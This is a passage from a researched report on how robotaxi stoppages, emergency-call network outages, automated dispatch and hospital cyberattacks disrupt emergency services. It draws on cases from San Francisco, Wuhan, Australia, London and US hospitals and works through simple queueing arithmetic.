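With fewer checks, the software crosses more junctions without human confirmation. But human answers can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

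People outside the company can't easily check whether the changes are enough. Markey's office asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their cars need remote help, which is the main unknown in the queue calculation, and all seven refused to say. At the hearing, Waymo also declined to say how many staff it had added. The city's fire and emergency management departments want their "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to that, according to KQED. On the night of the blackout, the city sent two such messages about the fire near Grant Avenue, at 5:32 and 5:37 pm, and a Waymo still blocked the street at 5:43.

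### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan in central China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic officer in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stopped in the middle of busy roads. Their doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into the traffic and called the police.

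One passenger's trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that his car stopped on an elevated ring road and he could not reach customer service. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. Police said nobody was injured, though videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending some stopped cars. Neither Reuters nor Wang mentions a delayed ambulance or fire engine, so the known effect on emergency services is the work the outage created for police.

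The cause is still not public. Police gave "system failure" as a preliminary finding, which could mean a fault in the cars, in Baidu's data centre or in the link between them. Some clues point to the link. An automated message in the passenger's car cited a "network issue", and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication failure more likely than a fault in the driving software. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) considered both explanations possible.

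*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a July commentary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, states as fact that the cars stopped as a precaution after losing contact with Baidu's cloud servers, but gives no source. Two weeks later, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By September, Baidu's service had restarted in some of Wuhan's outer districts, but the company still had not disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

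The incident therefore has to remain unclassified. It was "AI as origin" if the driving software failed, or "AI as carrier" if an ordinary network fault made the software stop the cars.

In San Francisco, the cars stopped one by one as they reached difficult junctions, and most drove on once a remote assistant had answered them. The Wuhan stoppage looks more like a common-cause failure, in which one fault disabled many cars directly. If the cars had lost their link to the remote assistants, extra assistants would have been little use. Cars that lose this link need to be able to get off the road on their own.

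### Fireworks and floods

San Francisco had two more notable stoppages in 2026, neither caused by a power cut. On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck among crowds leaving a fireworks display in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Once a car's battery is empty, an assistant can no longer get it moving, so it needs a tow truck.

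Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, told ABC7 that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once. Waymo attributed the disruption to extreme congestion. It is not known whether its cars lost their connection.

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo had reduced its fleet in advance, but one car still blocked traffic at a flooded junction and another became disabled elsewhere (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). The company suspended service at about 11 am, after several cars had caused traffic jams. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) also describes the cars as unable to get through the flooded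 streets. Before the next storms, Waymo withdrew its whole San Francisco fleet from 4 am on 23 November (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

Both stoppages are examples of "AI as carrier". They also show the limits of the changes made after the blackout. A map of areas without power helps a car at a dark traffic signal, but not in a flood or a crowd. Withdrawing the fleet works whatever the cause, if the company has enough warning.

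### Why a safe stop can be unsafe for a fleet

When a single car can't interpret a situation, stopping is usually a reasonable response. A stationary car can't run into a pedestrian, other drivers can go round it on a quiet street, and the fleet's assistants are free to answer at once. Waymo says that its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. This caution may be part of the reason, but crash rates don't measure how long stopped cars delay ambulances.

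The problem is greater when many cars stop for the same reason. Suppose each of 829 cars is stopped for 1 per cent of the time, at random and independently of the others. On average about eight are stopped, and there are hardly ever more than 20. If instead a shared fault stops all 829 together for 1 per cent of the time, the average is still about eight, but the whole fleet is stopped for more than three and a half days a year. A company that measured only the average could not distinguish the two cases.

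Real stoppages are somewhere in between, and they tend to coincide with surges in emergency calls, because blackouts, floods and big crowds disrupt many cars in one area and also lead to more calls there. Human drivers cause jams in these conditions too, but the cars in a robotaxi fleet all run the same software and wait for guidance from the same few dozen people.

An ambulance is also more likely to meet a stopped car when there are more of them. If its route crosses 15 junctions and each has a 1 per cent chance of being blocked by a stopped car, the chance of meeting at least one blockage is 14 per cent. If the chance at each junction is 10 per cent, the overall chance rises to 79 per cent. A crew can often drive around one blockage, but each additional blocked street leaves fewer alternative routes.

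Where a driverless car stops matters as much as the decision to stop. Engineers call the car's safe state its "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for four years that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard, and that a car which pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not has arguably failed to reach a safe state. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they cannot reach an assistant in time. This assumes that the car can get to the roadside without help and that there is room for it there, which there may not be in a jam.

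Withdrawing a fleet before an emergency avoids these problems, but it also removes a means of transport just when people may need to leave. This matters little while most residents have other ways to travel, but it would matter much more in a city that relied on robotaxis. Smith wants emergency plans to account for such dependence.

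## Emergency calls and ambulance dispatch

While a blocked street delays an ambulance already on its way, a failure in the emergency-call system can prevent one from setting out, because dispatchers don't know that a patient needs it.

### From the phone to the crew

A mobile call travels by radio to a mast and then through the phone company's network. If that network is down, the phone should switch to another company's, which Australian engineers call "camping on". The phone or the network estimates where the caller is, and a routing system uses that location to choose a call centre. A call-taker answers, confirms the address and asks questions to judge how urgent the case is, a step called triage. The answers go into the computer-aided dispatch software. A dispatcher or the software picks a vehicle, and the crew gets the address on a screen or by radio.

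| Step | What happens if it fails | Where AI sits |
|---|---|---|
| Phone network | The caller hears silence or an error message | Connecting a call does not require AI |
| Location and routing | The call reaches the wrong centre, or the crew goes to the wrong place | Mostly conventional software |
| Answering | The caller waits | Screening of some duplicate calls; voice systems on non-emergency lines |
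| Triage | The centre sends too much help or too little | Transcription, translation and suggested categories |
| Choosing a vehicle | A distant ambulance goes, or none | Mostly fixed rules, with some forecasting |
| Journey | The crew arrives late | Traffic signals and navigation |

The steps run in sequence, so good triage software can't help a caller whose call never connects. AI is used mostly in the middle steps, but most of the recent failures happened at the start.

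The amount of data that call-takers handle is growing. In March 2026 Illinois finished moving all 169 of its call centres to an internet-based system that can carry text, photos, video and more detailed locations, according to Hoodline's *Illinois 911 Finally Joins The Future* (2026). A call-taker who has to watch a video as well as listen will probably spend longer on the call, which makes software that sorts the material more attractive.

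### Screening calls in New Orleans

According to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026), New Orleans's 911 agency uses a tool from the company Carbyne to screen some duplicate reports of car crashes. The agency had been using it for about two years when a newspaper headline wrongly announced, in the summer of 2026, that the city would use AI instead of a human to answer 911 calls.

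The tool can take a call only if every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash already reported. It then works out whether the caller is calling about the same crash. If so, it can give information or updates, and if not, it passes the call to a person. The agency says it doesn't use the tool for other kinds of call and has safeguards so that callers can reach a human. The tool is a tightly limited AI controller while it handles a call.

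If the system fails to recognise a duplicate call, the caller waits for a person, as they would have done without it. The more serious mistake is to treat a new emergency as the known crash, because the caller may then believe that help is coming when nobody has sent any. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 0.13 square kilometres, or several city blocks, and a second collision in the traffic behind the first would fall inside it. Someone calling about the known crash can also have new information, such as a fire in one of the cars. TechSpot's account does not include error rates for either mistake.

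Researchers in Copenhagen have measured both kinds of error for a harder task, recognising cardiac arrest from what the caller says. For *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls* (2019), Blomberg, Folke and colleagues ran software on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, 918 of them about a cardiac arrest. The error counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

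| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Cardiac arrests missed | about 146 | about 252 |
| False alarms | about 2,900 | about 1,300 |

The software missed about 100 fewer cardiac arrests in the year but raised some 1,600 more false alarms, or between four and five a day. That looks worthwhile if the city has ambulances to spare, but less so when it has none. Because cardiac arrests are so rare, roughly four out of five of the software's alarms were false, even though it correctly classified about 97 per cent of the calls that did not involve one.

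A later randomised trial by the same group tested whether the alerts helped dispatchers. The software monitored 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242, and dispatchers saw the alert for about half of these. They recognised 93.1 per cent of confirmed cardiac arrests with an alert and 90.5 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The alerts added little because dispatchers already recognised most of the arrests that the software could detect. Both studies used software that predates modern language models, and newer systems may well be more accurate. But they are still likely to add less to a trained person's work than their accuracy alone would suggest.

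### How a call centre falls behind

Suppose a centre has 20 call-takers and a call takes 2.5 minutes on average, so together they can finish eight calls a minute. On an ordinary day, six calls a minute arrive at random, and each call-taker is busy about 75% of the time. Queueing theory predicts that about one caller in six has to wait, and that the average wait across all callers is around five seconds.

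A large power cut can increase calls by 40 per cent, as San Francisco's did in December 2025. Calls then arrive at 8.4 a minute, and the queue grows by 0.4 a minute. If three call-takers are also occupied, as San Francisco's dispatchers were while on hold with Waymo, capacity falls to 6.8 calls a minute.

| Situation | Calls per minute | Capacity per minute | Callers waiting after an hour | Wait for a new caller |
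|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 6 | 8 | Hardly any | Seconds |
| 40 per cent more calls | 8.4 | 8 | 24 | 3 minutes |
| The same, with three staff tied up | 8.4 | 6.8 | 96 | About 14 minutes |

Losing three of 20 people quadruples the queue and makes recovery far slower. If calls return to six a minute after an hour, the full team clears its 24 waiting callers in 12 minutes, while the team of 17 needs two hours to clear its 96.

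A tool like the one in New Orleans suits this situation best. With all 20 call-takers at work, screening out one call in 20 would just about stop the queue growing. With only 17, the tool would have to screen out nearly one call in five. That is possible after a pile-up that hundreds of people can see, but unlikely in a blackout, when callers report many different emergencies.

In practice, some callers hang up rather than wait 14 minutes. This shortens the queue without ending the emergency, and many of them ring again. Centres that try to call back people who were cut off add to their own workload.

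Some call centres are short of capacity even when nothing has failed. Duncan (2026), in *America's 911 System Is Facing Its Own Emergency*, describes how Caitlin Ditta began to haemorrhage at her home in Oakland, California, on 4 July 2023, a few weeks after giving birth. She and her husband both dialled 911 repeatedly, but nobody answered. After Oakland upgraded its dispatch system in 2024, the centre answered about half of its calls within 15 seconds, compared with a state standard of 90 per cent.

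### London, October 1992

On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began to rely on new software that tracked its vehicles and chose which one to send. Within hours, ambulances were arriving very late or in pairs. The official inquiry, led by Don Page, the head of another English ambulance service, published its *Report of the Inquiry into the London Ambulance Service* in February 1993. The report is still the best record of how automated dispatch can make its own overload worse. The software used fixed rules, so the incident's label is "no known AI role".

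Previously, staff had written calls on paper slips and picked vehicles themselves. The new system needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. It got this from automatic location equipment and from buttons that crews pressed as they set out, arrived and finished. The inquiry's account describes a loop:

1. Radio blackspots and busy channels lost some of the messages from vehicles. Crews sometimes pressed the wrong button, or took a different ambulance from the one the software had assigned. The software's picture of the fleet became less and less accurate.
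2. Working from that picture, the software sent distant ambulances when nearer ones were free, and sometimes sent two to the same patient. Fewer were left for the next call.
3. Whenever the software could not reconcile what it knew, it produced an exception message for staff to deal with. The messages came faster than staff could clear them. Older ones scrolled off the screen, and the growing list slowed the computer down.
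4. Patients whose ambulance had not come rang again. Staff took longer to answer the phones, and some of the new calls concerned emergencies already in the system.
5. Frustrated crews called the control room by radio, which made the channels busier still and led to more lost messages.

The software kept running on those two days. The inquiry concluded that it had largely worked as its designers intended, and that the design was at fault. The system coped on the first morning, when there were few calls and staff could correct its mistakes by hand. It failed as calls increased and staff no longer had time to make those corrections.

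The repeat calls in step 4 explain part of the speed of the collapse. If a share r of all calls leads to another call about the same emergency, a centre that would otherwise receive six calls a minute receives

6/(1 − r)

When r is 0.25, that comes to eight, which is the full capacity of the 20 call-takers above, even though no new emergency has occurred. Late ambulances are enough to start this, whatever the cause of the delay, such as a long wait to hand patients over at a crowded hospital.

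On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to choosing vehicles by hand while still recording calls on the computer, and this worked reasonably well. Early on 4 November, the system crashed. A programmer had left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance was sent, and after about three weeks the memory ran out. The backup server did not take over because nobody had finished setting it up for this partly manual arrangement. Staff printed out the open calls and continued on paper. Newspapers attributed 20 to 30 deaths to late ambulances in the first days, but the inquiry did not confirm that figure.

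Modern systems have satellite positioning and much better radio links, so the first step of the loop is less likely. But an AI dispatcher would depend on the same vehicle information, and would depend on it more if it did more than assign ambulances to calls. For instance, a dispatcher that moves idle ambulances towards forecast demand uses vehicle positions all day, so a wrong position would also affect ambulances that have no patient yet.

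### Calls that never arrive

The deadliest recent failure, in which AI had no known role, kept emergency calls from reaching call-takers. Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, engineers working for the Australian phone company Optus locked a network gateway to prepare for a firewall upgrade, without first diverting its traffic. For almost 14 hours, about three-quarters of Optus customers' calls to Triple Zero (000, the Australian emergency number) failed across South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales.

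Kerry Schott reviewed the outage for the Optus board, and TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, published a detailed account of her findings. Ordinary calls failed briefly, then went through another gateway, so most customers noticed nothing. Each emergency call needed a new registration, which did not work reliably. Of 605 emergency call attempts, 455 failed, 84 got through by another path within Optus, and 66 connected through a rival network.

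Nearly all of the failed emergency calls should have connected through camping on, in which a phone switches to another carrier's network. Optus had set phones to give up on an emergency connection after ten seconds, while other Australian companies allowed 150 to 600 seconds. The short limit appears to have made a successful switch less likely. Phones also lost time searching for 3G networks that no longer existed. Information Age reports that a switch could take 40 to 60 seconds, and that Schott thought few people in an emergency would stay on a silent line that long.

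Optus could have ended the outage much sooner. Alarms at Optus and its contractor Nokia went off soon after the work began, but engineers attributed them to the upgrade. Optus monitored Triple Zero calls only as a national total, which hid a regional failure of about 32 calls an hour. Five customers rang to report the problem, but the staff who answered followed a script and did not pass the reports on. Telstra, a rival company that answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, also missed the outage because an extra 66 calls over 14 hours was too few to notice, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Optus tested the service only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 pm. The senior official Chisholm recalled in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that Optus first told the government the fault had affected up to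 ten calls.

The number of deaths is less certain than the number of calls. Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, and Chisholm told senators there were three. By December 2025, Optus said police had told it that only two deaths were connected to the outage. Even a confirmed link would not prove that an earlier ambulance would have saved the patient. No court has ruled on the outage. In July 2026 the communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to the Federal Court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its duties to connect and carry emergency calls, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000.

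Schott blamed at least ten mistakes and a lack of care. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) objects that the review lists what people failed to notice without examining why, and that the engineer who locked the gateway was correctly following a procedure that three colleagues had checked. The objection seems right, because two of the decisions that made the outage worse were precautions. The engineer who planned the work isolated the equipment "to err on the side of caution", though earlier upgrades of the same type had not needed it. Optus had shortened the timer to fix an earlier problem in which one model of phone could not retry a failed emergency call.

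Working fallbacks can keep most emergency calls connecting when a network fails, as a Telstra failure on 8 July 2026 (no known AI role) showed. After maintenance, a server that keeps the mobile network's clocks in step restarted with the wrong date. At its peak, the fault affected about 45 per cent of all calls and data sessions. Telstra's chief executive said in *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady* that 59,321 emergency calls still connected and 611 met an error. Rival networks carried about 3,200 more emergency calls from Telstra customers than they do on average. Telstra ran a welfare check for each of the 611 and knows of no life-threatening outcome. This fault, too, went back to an earlier repair, in which someone had changed the equipment's design without documenting it properly.

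The two companies' figures are not fully comparable, because Telstra's cover its whole network while Optus's cover only the calls that one gateway should have handled. An obvious failure has an advantage over one that is hard to notice. When nearly half of all calls fail, everyone looks for the cause, and many phones lose their home network entirely, which is when camping on is designed to connect emergency calls through another carrier.

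### When the centre itself fails

Outages disrupted 911 calls in several American states in 2026, though AI is not known to have played a role in any of them. On 16 June, authorities in Arizona, Texas, Iowa and Washington reported 911 outages and gave residents other numbers to call. It was unclear that day what caused the outages or whether they were connected, according to News Radio 1410's *911 Problems Reported In Several States* (2026). In March, a mobile network outage cut off or delayed 911 calls in San Francisco for an afternoon while the call centre kept working, and officials suggested calling over Wi-Fi (Mission Local, 2026).

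Oakland's failure began at about 8:30 pm on 21 October, when the dispatch software froze and calls stopped coming through. Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026) reports that the phone lines and internet connection also failed, which suggests a common cause, though nobody had identified one by the next day. According to Barmann's *911 System Goes Down In Oakland For Unknown Reasons* (2026), it took about 75 minutes to reroute calls to the Alameda County sheriff's dispatchers. Oakland sent its own dispatchers to work there and at the fire department's centre, and police responded only to the most urgent calls. The fault also hit the city's 311 line for non-emergencies, so the city told people with flooding or major infrastructure problems to ring 911, even though that service was already disrupted.

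In Chicago, the phones at the 911 centre failed at about 7:30 am on 24 November and stayed down for an hour and a half. The backup line could take only one call at a time, and some people walked into police and fire stations to ask for help. The fullest account is an unsigned article on a local site, Focal News' *Chicago 911 Phone Outage Leaves Hundreds of Calls Unanswered* (2026), which puts the centre's usual load at nearly 4,000 calls a day. That would mean about 250 calls during the outage. If each call took 2.5 minutes, a single line could have handled 36 of them. The number of calls may have been higher, since an older report puts the centre's load at 18,000 a day, or more than 1,100 in 90 minutes.

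City officials said neither a cyberattack nor the dispatch software was to blame. Chicago plans to finish replacing that software, which is about 30 years old, on 7 December, according to WTTW News' *Chicago Set to Launch New Dispatch System* (2026). Dispatchers say they lack training on the new system and that it has flaws, while the city says it has increased training and dealt with the technical concerns. The dispatchers' complaint matters because the London inquiry found that neither the software nor its users had been ready.

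### Where the rerouted calls go

Rerouting connects callers to a person, but it also increases the workload at the centre that receives the calls. Suppose two neighbouring centres have 20 call-takers each, and one normally receives six calls a minute and the other four. If the first fails, the second receives ten calls a minute but can handle only eight, so 120 callers are waiting after an hour.

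Ten calls a minute at 2.5 minutes each keep 25 people busy, so at least six of the first centre's staff need to move to the second centre to answer calls faster than they arrive. They are free to go, but the second centre must have desks, headsets and logins for them. Rerouted calls also take longer, because the second centre's own staff may not know the streets and may have to pass each case to the other city's crews by phone or radio. If that adds a minute to each rerouted call, the calls keep 31 people busy, and 12 have to move.

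Urgent Communications' *Power failure knocks out Chicago's 911 call center* describes how this happened in Chicago during an earlier power failure. Calls went to the city's 311 centre, which had fewer call-takers, and callers faced delays. Service was close to normal after about an hour, once the 911 staff had moved there, with calls answered within three rings instead of one.

Rerouting calls to a neighbouring centre also fails if that centre depends on the system that failed. In January 2023, a network outage at Alberta's health service in Canada cut off hospitals' access to records and disrupted a health advice line and ambulance dispatch. Calgary's 911 centre was still working, but its calls took two to four minutes longer to reach the ambulance dispatchers, according to LiveWire Calgary's *AHS network outage has a local impact on Calgary 911 operations* (2023).

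Merging small centres is a popular way to get more out of the same staff, because a larger team handles a local surge in calls better. It also leaves fewer nearby centres to take over if one fails. Seven centres in Lake County, Illinois, merged in November 2025 to serve 30 police and fire agencies. Lake & McHenry County Scanner (2026) reported that the new centre had an outage in January 2026, while the other centres in the area seem to have kept working. Before the merger, a similar fault in one centre would have left six others to share its calls.

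## Hospitals that lose their digital systems

A hospital that loses its computers usually keeps its staff, beds and drugs, but it treats fewer people, and the patients it turns away add to the work of ambulance crews and other hospitals. AI had no known role in the attacks and outages that researchers have measured. These cases show what happens when software a hospital depends on fails, which is a starting point for working out what AI adds to the risk.

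### What paper can and cannot replace

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries. Hospitals lost patient records, telephones, pagers, medication systems, anaesthetic machines, fetal monitors, digital X-rays and laboratory systems.

Work throughout a hospital slows down when the network fails. For a blood test, a doctor normally orders the test on a screen, the laboratory scans a barcode on the tube, and the result appears in the patient's record. Without the network, even if the machine that analyses the blood still works, somebody has to write out the request and carry it to the laboratory, a technician types in the details, and the result comes back by telephone or on foot.

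The best measurements of lost capacity come from payment claims to Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked these claims to a database of ransomware attacks. The number of patients a hospital treated fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week of an attack, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). An earlier draft (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, *Hacked to Pieces?*), covering 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021, found that ambulances brought in 26 per cent fewer patients and outpatient revenue from imaging fell by 44 per cent. It found no noticeable change in the number of clinicians at work, so a shortage of staff can't explain the drop.

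Ransomware attacks reduced admissions by similar amounts at rural and urban hospitals (14.7 and 16.9 per cent respectively), according to *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack*.

Longer treatment times alone can overload an emergency department. Suppose a department has 40 treatment places and each patient occupies one for four hours, so it can treat ten patients an hour. If working on paper adds an hour to each stay, it can treat only eight. With nine patients arriving every hour, a department that previously kept up would see its queue grow by one patient an hour.

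In the Medicare data, patient numbers recovered within three weeks. Many hospitals take longer than that to get their computers back. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports an average downtime of more than 24 days after a successful attack. Staff probably find better workarounds as they go along. Clinicians in San Diego said the first two weeks of a month-long attack there were the worst.

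### Where the diverted patients go

Ambulance diversion relieves the hospital in this example. If ambulances bring in 28 per cent of its patients, as they did at two San Diego hospitals, diverting them cuts arrivals from nine an hour to about 6.5 and utilisation to 0.81. But if one neighbouring hospital of the same size, also receiving nine patients an hour, takes all the diverted patients, it gets 11.5 an hour and can treat only ten. If three such hospitals share them equally, each runs at a utilisation of 0.98 and can keep up only if nothing else goes wrong.

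Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire detected network trouble on 8 November 2026. By the second day of its phone and internet outage, it could not accept incoming patients and had cancelled outpatient laboratory and radiology appointments, according to McLaughlin's *Monadnock Community Hospital faces second day of phone and internet outages* (2026). The hospital missed its 30 November target for restoring services and then stopped giving a date, McLaughlin reported in *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems* (2026).

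Ambulances had been going to other hospitals since 9 November. This strained Cheshire Medical Center, another hospital in the area, which in early December asked crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere when this was safe (EMS1, *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another*, 2026). That request began to spread the strain to more hospitals.

Even a short ambulance diversion can matter if no other hospital offers the same care. In October 2026 a cyberattack led the University of New Mexico's health system to divert ambulances for about two hours. The system has the state's only burn unit and only Level 1 trauma centre, the highest grade, as Greig (2026) notes in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*.

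### The San Diego study

The most detailed study of crowding at neighbouring hospitals covers a ransomware attack on Scripps Health that began on the evening of 1 May 2021. Scripps ran four acute hospitals in San Diego County that together handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. They lost their electronic records and imaging systems, and the disruption lasted four weeks.

In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) examined 19,857 visits to two emergency departments at their own institution, which the attackers had not hit. They compared the four weeks of the ransomware attack on Scripps with the four weeks before it and the four weeks after Scripps had fully recovered. The last row of the table covers the whole county.

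| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals in four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Median emergency stay of admitted patients | 10.2 h | 13.7 h | 11.3 h |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Hours of diversion per day, all hospitals added together | 27 | 47 | 31 |

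The longer stays did more to fill the departments than the extra admissions. The average number of people in a department equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long they stay. About 58 patients a day were admitted through the two departments before the attack, and they occupied roughly 25 places at any time. During the attack there were about 62 a day, only 7 per cent more, but they occupied about 35 places. (These are approximations, because the calculation strictly needs average stays and the study gives medians.)

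Some of the increase probably had other causes. Visits were still about 10 per cent above their earlier level after Scripps had recovered, which could reflect a seasonal rise or patients who had not yet gone back to their usual hospital. Daily visits during the attack were 15 per cent higher than in the four weeks before it, but only 5 per cent higher than in the four weeks after it. The rise in ambulance arrivals is more convincing, because they were 35 per cent higher than before the attack and 23 per cent higher than after it.

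The paper labels several figures as means with standard deviations, but they appear to be four-week totals and percentages. For example, it gives admissions before the attack as 1,614 with a standard deviation of 26.4, and 1,614 is 26.4 per cent of the 6,114 visits. On this reading, the number of admissions rose during the attack, but the share of visits that ended in admission fell from 26.4 to 24.5 per cent. The significance test reported for admissions seems to apply to that share.

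The two hospitals treated stroke patients as quickly as before, even though they had twice as many. The median time from arrival to a completed brain scan was 19 minutes before the attack and 18 during it. But this measure leaves out any extra time in the ambulance.

There is strong evidence that an attack on one hospital sends patients to others. Abouk and Powell (2024), in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*, found that emergency visits in California temporarily fell at attacked hospitals and rose at others nearby. In the Medicare data, the total number of emergency visits in a hospital market hardly changed during an attack, which suggests that neighbours took in nearly all the displaced patients. The estimate of crowding in San Diego is less certain because it comes from two hospitals and a single attack.

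### Fewer ambulances for the next call

Crowding in an emergency department can delay ambulances for people who have not yet called for help. When the department has no free place, an ambulance crew has to stay with its patient until staff can take over. Diverting ambulances to other hospitals also makes their drives longer.

Suppose a city has 30 ambulances and each call occupies one for an hour, so the fleet can handle 30 calls an hour. If 24 calls come in each hour, utilisation is 0.8. If diversion then adds 8 minutes of driving and crowding adds 12 minutes to the handover, each call takes 80 minutes and the fleet can handle only 22.5 an hour. Utilisation rises to 1.07 and calls start to queue, even though the number of ambulances and the number of calls haven't changed.

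This part of the cascade is plausible, but Dameff and colleagues did not measure handover times or count free ambulances in San Diego. Diversion can also cause more diversion. Hospitals there could put themselves on diversion, and the need for it was normally reviewed every two hours. The health system that took in Scripps's patients declared its own internal disaster at the start of the attack, which let it divert ambulances without those reviews.

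### Do patients die?

To estimate deaths, Neprash and colleagues studied patients who were already in hospital when an attack began. This is a sensible choice because the attack could not have influenced who was admitted. Patients who arrive later are harder to compare, since an attacked hospital may turn away the most serious cases.

People still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently gone home. The researchers therefore made two comparisons:

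1. At attacked hospitals, they compared deaths among patients present when the attack began with deaths among patients whose stay had ended in the five weeks before.
2. They made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack. These were either similar hospitals elsewhere in the state or hospitals that attackers would hit later.

They then subtracted the second difference from the first. The result is the effect of the attack, assuming both groups of hospitals would have followed the same pattern without it.

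The in-hospital death rate rose from about 3.7 per cent by 1.27 percentage points compared with the first control group and 1.40 compared with the second, according to Neprash and colleagues' appendix. This is a relative increase of 34 to 38 per cent, or about one additional death for every 71 to 79 patients in hospital when the attack began.

The evidence that attacks increase deaths in hospital is fairly strong, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The standard errors imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 points for the lower estimate. That estimate barely changed when the researchers added patients' ages, illnesses and treatments to the model, or when they left out the two largest attacks, though leaving those out made it less certain. The earlier draft put the increase at only 0.77 points with the first control group, so the result depends somewhat on how the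 researchers set up the analysis.

The draft also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days, so it is unclear to what extent attacks caused additional deaths or changed when or where very ill people died.

SecureWorld (2024) reports an estimate that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That range matches the draft's death rates if about 5,500 patients were in hospital when attacks began. The published rates would give 70 to 77 deaths for the same number of patients. These figures exclude younger patients and people with private insurance.

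Patients already in neighbouring hospitals did not die noticeably more often. For hospitals in the same regional market, the appendix makes a rise of more than about 0.4 percentage points unlikely, from a base of 4 per cent. For the nearest hospital, which may receive the most displaced patients, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise of 0.9 points. The estimate also leaves out people who died on a longer ambulance journey.

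Straw and colleagues cite a much more alarming result for cardiac arrest. During an attack, the share of patients at neighbouring hospitals who survived with good brain function fell from 40 per cent to 4.5 per cent. But cardiac arrests are rare, and one survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5 per cent, so a few different outcomes could change the result greatly. The result is therefore a poor basis for predicting deaths in future attacks, though it does justify studying more of them.

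Individual cases can show how harm happens, but not how often. The 2024 attack on Synnovis, which ran laboratory services for London hospitals, reportedly led to 170 cases of patient harm through cancelled transfusions and operations, and to one confirmed death. Straw and colleagues also searched Reddit and found 184 posts describing harm. Some described failures that medical papers had missed, such as electronic doors that kept staff from a patient who needed life-saving treatment. Clinicians checked that the posts were relevant, but nobody could check them against medical records.

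A short attack can do much less damage. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6 per cent, and detected no difference in deaths. Dameff and colleagues point out that WannaCry was halted within a day and hospitals recovered fairly quickly.

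### One faulty update, 759 hospitals

Hospital computers can fail without an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update for its Falcon software to millions of Windows computers at once. A programming error in the update made each computer that installed it crash and restart. Falcon monitors computers for signs of attack from deep inside the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine instead of a single program.

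A single transmission over the internet distributed the fault, but technicians had to visit every machine to repair it because they could not install the fix remotely. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 affected computers and 20 technicians who each need 15 minutes per computer. Repairing them all would take more than 62 hours, but the technicians could restore the 300 computers in the emergency department, operating theatres and laboratories in under four hours if they started there.

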